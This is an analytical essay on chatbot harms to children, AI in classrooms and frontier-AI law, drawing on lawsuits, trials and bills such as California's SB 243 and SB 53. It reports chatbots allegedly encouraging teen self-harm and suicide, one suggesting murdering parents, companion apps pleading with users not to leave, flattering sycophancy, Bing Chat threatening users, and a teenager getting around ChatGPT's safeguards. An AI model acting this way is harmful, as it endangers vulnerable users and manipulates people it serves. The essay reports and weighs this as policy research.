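Many of the campaigners, lawyers and state attorneys general who took on Meta have now turned their attention to chatbots. At a summit in October 2026, children's advocates compared AI to "social media on steroids", as Luscombe (2026) reports in *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*.

At home, the main worry is AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. At school, the worry is that pupils who let a chatbot do their work will learn less. Researchers have run good trials of AI in lessons but almost none of AI companionship among children, so the evidence about schools is much stronger.

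### How children use chatbots

In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2025, 64 percent of American teenagers said they used chatbots. It is less clear how many use them for company. In July 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and over half used one regularly, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, cites a narrower figure from the same survey, that 33 percent had used one for purposes such as emotional support, friendship or romance. Another survey, cited in Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), put the share who use chatbots for companionship at 15 percent. The 72 percent includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, whom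 the 15 percent leaves out.

OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Both figures could be true even if ChatGPT causes problems for some teenagers. If one teenager in twenty spent two hours a day on it and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The second figure doesn't rule out other uses, since a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also confide in it at night.

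### What the families and the states allege

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued Character.AI that October. In another case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the company's founders, agreed in principle to settle these and other cases. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, and no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

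The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, say that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility and has said in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

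One of the newest cases involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told reporters that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father believes the chatbot convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

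States have followed families in suing OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. Their main charge is deception. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was giving dangerous medical advice, feeding delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. The states also allege that OpenAI made its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them, and collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

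As in the case against Meta, a state can win on deception without proving that the product affected a child's mind. The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and large passages of their suits are identical, so the suits are not independent findings. Some of the demands also go well beyond children. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

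OpenAI replies that it already has parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for teenagers. It says it wants rules for the whole industry, not one company.

### What a single case can show

Case reports have persuaded doctors before. Eight children were enough for the Seattle team to recognise the pattern they later named fetal alcohol syndrome, because the children looked alike. Suicides have no comparable shared feature that would identify chatbots as a cause. More than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide in a typical year. If 64 percent of them used chatbots, the same share as among teenagers generally, more than 640 would have been users even if chatbots had no effect on suicide.

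Unhappy teenagers may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which would raise the number further even if chatbots did no harm. Research on social media and depression has the same problem.

The lawsuits do contain written records of the conversations, which social media researchers rarely had. If a chatbot encouraged a child's suicidal plans or helped him hide them, the log proves it. That is enough to show a defect in the product, whatever else was going on in the child's life, just as a faulty brake is a defect even if the driver was also speeding. The log does not show that the child would otherwise have lived, or how often such conversations happen.

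Lawsuits also cannot show how often a chatbot helps. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the chatbot made one in 10,000 of them worse and led ten in 10,000 to call a friend or a helpline. Each week it would harm 120 people and help 1,200, but lawyers would hear only about the 120. The lawsuits might look the same if it harmed 1,200 and helped 120.

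### Studies of loneliness and dependence

The largest trial came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any subject they liked. Those assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose any subject, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

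The result that got the most attention was that heavier users, in every version, were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. It is also the weakest result, because people chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT leaves people better or worse off than not using it.

In a smaller trial, described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend three weeks either chatting daily with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. They found no significant effect on people's social lives or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

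The trial is a useful check on the claim that companions are inherently addictive, but it was too small to detect rare harms. A rule of thumb in medicine is that if nobody in a group of n people suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. About 90 people chatted to Replika, so the trial could have missed a harm that affects one user in 30. People assigned to use a companion for three weeks may also differ from those who seek one out and use it for years.

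*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found a less reassuring pattern among such people. It surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and invited them to a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with the bots was associated with lower wellbeing, apparently because people who relied on them spent less time with other humans. But only 439 people, or 37 percent, answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this by estimating who was likely to drop out, so the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate. As nobody assigned people to use the app, something else, such as a bereavement or an illness, could have led them both to turn to the bots and to spend less time with other people.

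The evidence about the products' design is better. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School audited six major companion apps and found that five used emotional manipulation when a user tried to say goodbye. One bot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In experiments, such messages made people stay significantly longer, out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

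All of the trials recruited adults. Common Sense Media and others argue that the effects on children are likely to be worse. Torney (2025) told a Senate committee that companions give teenagers endless praise at an age when they need the challenges of real relationships. Bernstein adds that the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop earlier than those that control impulses. Both arguments are plausible, but neither can replace a trial with teenagers, and a long trial would raise ethical problems. Researchers could instead study what happened after Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. Even lawyers for the families suing the company worried about the effects of suddenly cutting off dependent teenagers.

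### Companion bots as medical products

Bernstein's proposal is the most detailed attempt to apply public health lessons to chatbots. She divides the harm into three layers. The first is missing guardrails, as when a bot encourages self-harm or talks sexually with a child. The second is addictive design, including flattery and bots that pretend to have feelings. The third is the loss of social skills, because children who talk to a bot that never disagrees with them get less practice dealing with people who disagree.

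She starts from the gap between medicines and software. Approval takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, while most software needs none, and Bernstein thinks the experience of social media has shown that this gap is no longer justified. Her plan has four main parts:

1. **Approval before sale.** A company would have to show that its bot keeps within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.
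2. **Monitoring after sale.** Companies would have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as rising hours, for as long as the product is on the market. They already collect much of this data for advertising and training.
3. **Recalls.** A regulator could order an unsafe bot off the market until its maker fixed it. Carmakers already repair some faults by sending a software update to the car, and a company could fix a chatbot the same way.
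4. **Limits for minors.** Laws that bar children from companion bots would act as recalls of products that nobody has shown to be safe for them.

Bernstein wants recalls first, because millions of people already use these products. The regulator could be the Federal Trade Commission, a new body or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. She expects it to order few recalls, since most companies act voluntarily once they know that a regulator can force them. She also argues that a rule would make it easier for companies to make their bots less addictive. Few will do it alone, because they would lose users to competitors that do not.

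Bernstein cites the US Surgeon General's 2023 finding that a lack of social connection affects health about as much as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. That finding covers people who lack human contact for any reason, so it would apply to chatbots only if they cause people to lose contact. The one trial with a comparison group found no sign of this in three weeks.

The approval part of the plan would be the hardest to carry out. A company can test for missing guardrails fairly cheaply by having researchers pose as distressed teenagers and recording the replies. Showing that a bot does not displace friendships could take years, and AI companies replace their models every few months. Tests can also miss rare disasters. To rule out a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 test users with no cases among them. Few drug trials are that large, so the reporting duty may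 be the most valuable part of Bernstein's plan.

Calling a ban a recall is also somewhat misleading. Bernstein is right that over a third of drug applications receive a letter asking for improvements, and that most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. A company can likewise fix a recalled product and start selling it again. But the bills she has in mind would bar minors from any bot that simulates companionship. A company that proved its companion was good for lonely 15-year-olds still couldn't offer it to them unless legislators changed the law.

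The legal basis is another obstacle, because American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An article in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues for keeping that rule. It reasons that mental health chatbots offer general coping skills and do not claim to treat any illness, so companies should not have to bear the cost of medical approval. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, from the research institute Data & Society, describes how people regularly use general chatbots for mental health support. Bernstein would therefore regulate by impact instead of intent. An op-ed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly argues that companies should prove a product is safe for developing brains before they release it, which is close to the Wingspread burden of proof.

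At a meeting in November 2025, FDA staff asked outside advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to depressed children. The advisers sat in silence, according to Law360, and their chair then said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

### The laws so far

American states have acted quickly but modestly. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. The table shows some of the main laws and federal bills.

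| Measure | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Makes companies respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that the bot is not human | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Similar duties, plus extra protections for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Prohibits manipulative features that keep users engaged | Became law in March 2026 |
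| CHAT Act | Would require a parent's consent | US Senate bill, 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Would bar under-18s from companion bots | US Senate bill, 2025 |
| CHATBOT Act | Would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications | US Senate bill, 2026 |

SB 243 is the best-known of these laws. A company that runs a companion chatbot in California must tell users that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have and publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the bot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop the bot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation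 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion bots from children if the bots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the stricter bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. According to the Inquirer op-ed, China went further in 2026, when it moved to bar companies from offering virtual companions or intimate relationships to anyone under 18. This weakens the argument that such limits would hand China the lead in AI.

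New York's law took effect about 13 months after Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and three years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the first binding rule on cigarettes came 15 years after the first strong evidence of harm. Legislators acted on case reports about chatbots and their experience with social media, before researchers had shown an average harm in children. The delayed-learning argument is therefore wrong about the timing here, although its supporters can fairly reply that the rules are mild. Most only require safeguards that were missing. A reminder every three hours that a bot is artificial is unlikely to mean much to a teenager who already knows that and loves the bot anyway.

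The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) describes states as choosing between the risk of leaving observed harms alone and the risk of adopting untested policies while the evidence is still developing. It compares the situation with social media, where policy fell behind the platforms.

### The case against copying social media rules

Alex Ambrose of ITIF, the think tank that objected to rules based on worst-case scenarios, accepts that child suicides and violent shootings show a "clear need" for effective rules on chatbots. But she thinks legislators are recycling ideas that failed for social media, such as age checks for all users, content restrictions and bans for minors. She argues that age checks force adults to hand over personal information and that bans keep children from useful tools. She also warns that dozens of different state laws would burden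 companies without protecting children.

Instead, Ambrose wants Congress to require a "child flag" in phones and computers. A parent would switch it on once while setting up a child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. She also recommends better parental controls, procedures for conversations about suicide, clear standards for AI that offers professional services, and money for research.

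Early results from Australia give her some support. Three months after the age limit took effect, most children were still using social media. But that is a short test, and few other governments have tried such a rule, so it is too soon to say that the approach has failed. The child flag depends on parents to turn it on, and the children most at risk may be those whose parents do not.

Ambrose's least convincing advice to policymakers is not to "scapegoat sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted it more. A company that measures success by user satisfaction will tend to make its chatbots more flattering, and parents cannot correct that with a time limit.

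Bernstein's argument about parents is stronger. The best argument for phone and social media rules was that no child could quit alone without losing touch with friends. That does not apply to a companion bot, because a teenager's friends are not on it. If one family takes the app away, the child loses only the bot. The collective action problem with companion bots is mostly among companies, as she says, and rules on design would address it more directly than an age limit.

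### The benefits to users

Chatbots help some people with problems they already had, whereas cigarettes relieve a craving that smoking mostly creates. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 percent said it had halted their suicidal thoughts, a finding Bernstein mentions in a footnote. Like the lawsuits, this evidence consists of personal accounts with no comparison group, and it deserves about the same weight. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that bans would cut young people off from support at any hour, patient tutoring and a place to practise social skills.

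Better evidence comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built. The trial included 210 adults, and the symptoms of those with depression fell by about half on average over four weeks, much more than in a waiting-list group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. Some of the benefit may have come from attention and hope, which people on a waiting list don't get. Still, the trial shows that a company could test a mental health chatbot before selling it, as Bernstein proposes, and that a good one might pass.

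In the earlier worked example's terms, B is larger for chatbots than it was for cigarettes, and its size depends on the rule. Requiring a bot to respond properly to a suicidal child gives up almost nothing and would be justified even if such conversations rarely caused harm. Ambrose and Bernstein agree on that. A rule against bots begging users not to leave gives up little more. Barring all minors from all companion bots gives up whatever help the bots provide, and the case for it depends on the claim with the weakest evidence, that they damage friendships. For now the evidence supports strict rules on design and safety, with reporting to a regulator, better than it supports a complete ban.

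### Is AI the new classroom phone?

Bernstein's third layer, the loss of social skills, also concerns teachers. At a Brookings (2026) event on her proposal, one speaker said that pupils can hardly learn if they do not trust their teacher, get on with classmates or accept feedback. Most of the debate about AI in schools, however, is about ordinary chatbots and homework, which researchers have studied in proper experiments.

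In 2025, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues published the best-known experiment on chatbots in schools. They randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand pupils in total, to three groups. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam on the same material without help. During practice, one group used a standard chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutoring version that had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third had only books and notes.

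| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice scores | Exam scores, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

If pupils without AI had scored 30 out of 100 in both parts, those with the standard chatbot would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Those with the tutor would have scored 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam.

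Judging by the logs, this was probably because pupils with the standard chatbot often just asked it for the answer, so they got through the problems without learning the method. They did not realise they had done worse in the exam. Pupils with the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better than the others. Parents and teachers who judge AI by homework marks or by what pupils say about it could therefore be badly misled.

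The tutoring version only prevented the loss, although supporters of AI tutoring often cite it as a success. Practice scores more than doubled, but the pupils learned no more than those with a textbook. The trial tested pupils straight after each session, so it could not measure effects that build up over a year. It also used a 2023 model that got only about half of the problems right. Current models almost never fail at high school maths, which removes the errors that misled some pupils but also gives pupils less reason to check the answers.

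### Newer trials

Later trials have mostly studied AI designed for teaching or used under close supervision, with better results. In Benin City, Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested after-school sessions in which teachers guided pupils as they worked with a chatbot. After six weeks, these pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on tests than pupils who did not take part. Part of that gain must come from the extra hours of teaching, which the other pupils did not get.

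In late 2025, Google DeepMind and the British education company Eedi tested Google's tutoring model in an online maths service with 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Human tutors checked each AI message before pupils saw it, and sent about three-quarters with little or no change. Pupils taught this way solved 66 percent of problems on the next topic, against 61 percent for pupils with human tutors alone. The trial was small and Google sells the model, but human tutoring is a demanding comparison because it is usually much better than a textbook.

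In a 2026 trial, Angel Chung, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 800 high school students in Taiwan the same AI tutor for a Python programming course. For half of them, software also chose each student's next problem based on how the student was doing. That half scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI, about 17 times the gain from a year of locked phone pouches in the more favourable American study. The trial shows that a better design helps, but it did not compare AI with ordinary teaching, because both halves had a tutor.

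Unsupervised use still looks harmful. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported a trial with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who had to learn an unfamiliar tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. The AI group was not significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better than those who had it write the code. The participants were adults, but they behaved much like the Turkish pupils. The result is more credible because it is unwelcome to Anthropic, which sells such assistants.

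Phones distract pupils from lessons, while chatbots can do their work for them or help to teach them. As a result, AI has larger measured effects than phones, both good and bad.

### Governments pulling both ways

Governments have not waited for these results either. In September 2025 Estonia began giving AI tools to about 20,000 pupils in the upper years of school and training their teachers to use them. The same month, Beijing introduced at least eight hours of AI lessons a year for its pupils. But China's education ministry told primary schools not to let pupils use tools that generate open-ended content on their own. That restriction fits the trials quite well, since the youngest pupils still have the most basic skills to learn.

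Others have reversed their policies. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the restriction four months later. South Korea introduced digital textbooks with built-in AI in March 2025. By August its parliament had downgraded them to optional material, after teachers and parents complained about screen time, mistakes and a rushed introduction. Both reversals took only months, which suggests that school policies on AI are still easy to correct in Collingridge's sense. That may change once schools have signed long contracts and rebuilt their courses around a product.

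In January 2026 the British government said it would bring AI tutoring to up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils by the end of 2027, and three months later it announced that its guidance against phones in schools would become binding. The two policies are compatible if the tutors work like the supervised ones in the trials. The most damage in Turkey came when pupils had a standard chatbot and no one to stop them asking it for the answers. Neither policy covers this kind of use, because most of it happens at home. Schools can respond by having pupils do more of their graded work in class and on paper.

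## The tobacco comparison in laws on advanced AI

Most chatbot laws respond to harms that families say have already happened. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mainly concern harms that nobody has yet seen, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Supporters of these laws therefore use the history of tobacco differently, to argue that governments should find out what companies know before there are victims.

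### California's vetoed bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage.

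Critics said that the bill would slow AI development and that it would miss dangerous models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) explains how it might have missed them. The bill applied only to models above both its computing and cost thresholds, and computing keeps getting cheaper. One projection had the cost of 10²⁶ operations falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would soon have stopped covering models of that size. An early draft also covered any model that performed as well as those above the computing threshold, but legislators removed that clause under industry pressure.

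Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements as examples of a growing demand for "evidence-based AI policy".

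### What the state's experts took from tobacco and oil

The same month, Newsom asked three academics to lead an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which was published in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence includes more than harm people have already suffered. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode, and policymakers can also learn from simulations and from the history of other industries.

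Two of the cases involve companies that concealed risks they knew about. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. Oil companies did much the same with climate change. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after a Stanford engineer warned its own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

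Bommasani and colleagues drew four main recommendations from these cases. Companies should publish how they test their models and manage the risks. Outside researchers should be able to test models without fear of being sued. The law should protect whistleblowers, and a reporting system should track harmful incidents after models are released, as regulators already do for medicines. They added that AI companies might not share the tobacco companies' motives and that many had already published safety plans.

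They also thought the evidence had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both warnings came from the companies, whereas the tobacco companies' findings came out through whistleblowers and courts.

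### What SB 53 kept

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

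| Recommendation | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model |
| Outside testing | Large developers must say how far outsiders helped to assess a model, but need not involve any |
| Whistleblower protection | Companies may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers |
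| Incident reporting | Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits all disappeared. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), describes late amendments that narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

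The history of tobacco suggests that the audits were the most serious loss. A cigarette maker in 1955 could easily have published a reassuring safety plan. Bommasani and colleagues likewise write that transparency alone is insufficient and that someone independent has to check what companies say. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

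### States and Congress

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting for frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose co-authors include two leaders of the California report, argues that how California carries out its law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

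Congress may override all three laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft that would also override state laws. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

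The House draft would require roughly what California already does and stop states from going further, much like the 1965 cigarette label law, which barred states from requiring stronger warnings. The comparison fits the Senate draft less well, because California's SB 53 gives nobody the power to block a release.

### Is asking for evidence a delaying tactic?

Casper and colleagues accept that policymakers need evidence, but object to requiring strong evidence before any action, because companies control much of it and rarely publish bad news. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. The available evidence is also weighted towards harms that have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster when it was destroyed in 1986.

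They then print three passages with the subject blanked out and ask the reader which came from the debate about AI.

| From the passage | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" | A cancer doctor testifying to Congress, 1965 | Smoking |
| "current evidence suggests otherwise" | Lofgren and other members of Congress, 2024 | SB 1047 |
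| "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time" | Fred Singer, 1990 | Climate change |

They are hard to tell apart, but that shows only that people ask for evidence in the same words whether they are right or wrong to ask. The doctor was wrong in 1965 because the evidence already existed. In 1998, someone who asked for "reasonably positive evidence" before telling parents to keep peanuts from babies would have been right. Casper and colleagues end with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay", but delaying the peanut advice would have spared some children an allergy.

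Casper and colleagues make a much better argument about kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

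The earlier worked example supports them. A duty to keep and share records has a small B, so it is worth imposing even if the chance of serious harm is low. The records also improve the next decision because, in Kaivanto's model, a regulator with better evidence catches more harmful technologies and raises fewer false alarms.

### Fifteen rules that would produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and record which governments had adopted them by February 2025. The last column below applies the same list to SB 53, which passed later.

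| Objective | EU | US federal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A government institute that studies AI risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | Yes | Proposed in part | No |
| 3. Basic facts about each model and its intended uses | Yes | No | Partly |
| 4. Companies' own risk assessments | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Risk assessments by independent outsiders | Partly | No | Partly |
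| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7. Reports on use and effects after release | Yes | No | No |
| 8. A description of security measures | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9. Records of computing power | Partly | Proposed in part | No |
| 10. A description of shutdown procedures | Partly | No | No |
| 11. Access to these documents for the public and officials | Partly | No | Partly |
| 12. Courts' power to compare companies' documents | No | No | No |
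| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | Partly | No | In a separate law |
| 14. Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Partly |
| 15. Incident reporting | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the seven governments Casper and colleagues examined had adopted a rule that would let a court compare a company's safety documents with its competitors' after its model caused harm, to see whether it had taken less care. Unless records are compulsory, a company is safer in court if it looks less closely at its own product and doesn't write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit.

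They consider the burden on developers light, since the leading companies have already promised to do much of this. That is probably right for companies with revenue above $500 million. The harder problem is that a company required to write a risk assessment can write a vague one. Of the rules on the list, outside assessment and comparison in court deal with this best. SB 53 has only a weak version of outside assessment and nothing on comparison in court.

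### How far the two sides agree

The best-known academic statement on the other side is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others. They argue that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting a costly or hard-to-reverse policy to address it. In the meantime, they want researchers and officials to list the risks, study how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies and plan which ones would suit which conditions. Casper and colleagues find these steps easy to agree with but too vague to use. For example, a large catalogue of AI risks already existed.

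The two sides disagree less than the tobacco quotations suggest. Both accept that gaps in the science can justify holding back the most restrictive rules. The 2024 article called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, but did not say what governments should do about them. A year later, Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommended disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. All four are also on the list of 15.

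They still differ over costly rules when the evidence is incomplete, a disagreement that more disclosure would narrow but not end. The California report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative. A government that waits for a firm measurement may therefore never act on a new danger, but acting without one could mean banning something harmless.

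### What AI companies know

The tobacco companies had fewer secrets than people often assume. Doll and Hill published their findings in 1950, and the oil companies' forecasts matched those of independent academics. The companies hid the fact that their own scientists agreed with the outsiders. AI companies know things that outsiders can't find out for themselves. Only they can test an unreleased model unless they let others in, and only they can count how people use a released one, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. So the case for compulsory disclosure is stronger for AI than for cigarettes.

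The case for accusing AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies is weaker. Casper and colleagues cite no AI company document equivalent to the tobacco industry's "doubt is our product" memo. AI companies have often warned about their own products, and some critics think the companies exaggerate future dangers.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge what happens inside AI companies. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was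 how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Either account could be true, since a company can have good reasons to control sensitive information. But the dispute exposes a gap in SB 53. The law protects safety staff who take certain warnings to the authorities or to managers, but not those who take them to outside evaluators, the people most likely to understand them. If companies can decide alone what their researchers may tell evaluators, outside testing depends on the companies' goodwill.

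### Industry money and industry influence

Tobacco companies paid for research that sustained doubt about the harms of smoking, and some critics see a parallel in AI. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the two industries and found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. They ask readers to imagine a health policy conference that discusses smoking and gets much of its funding from tobacco companies.

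Their figures show how many researchers have ties to the industry, but not whether the ties changed anyone's findings. Computer scientists and technology companies also have ordinary reasons to work together, as engineers and manufacturers do.

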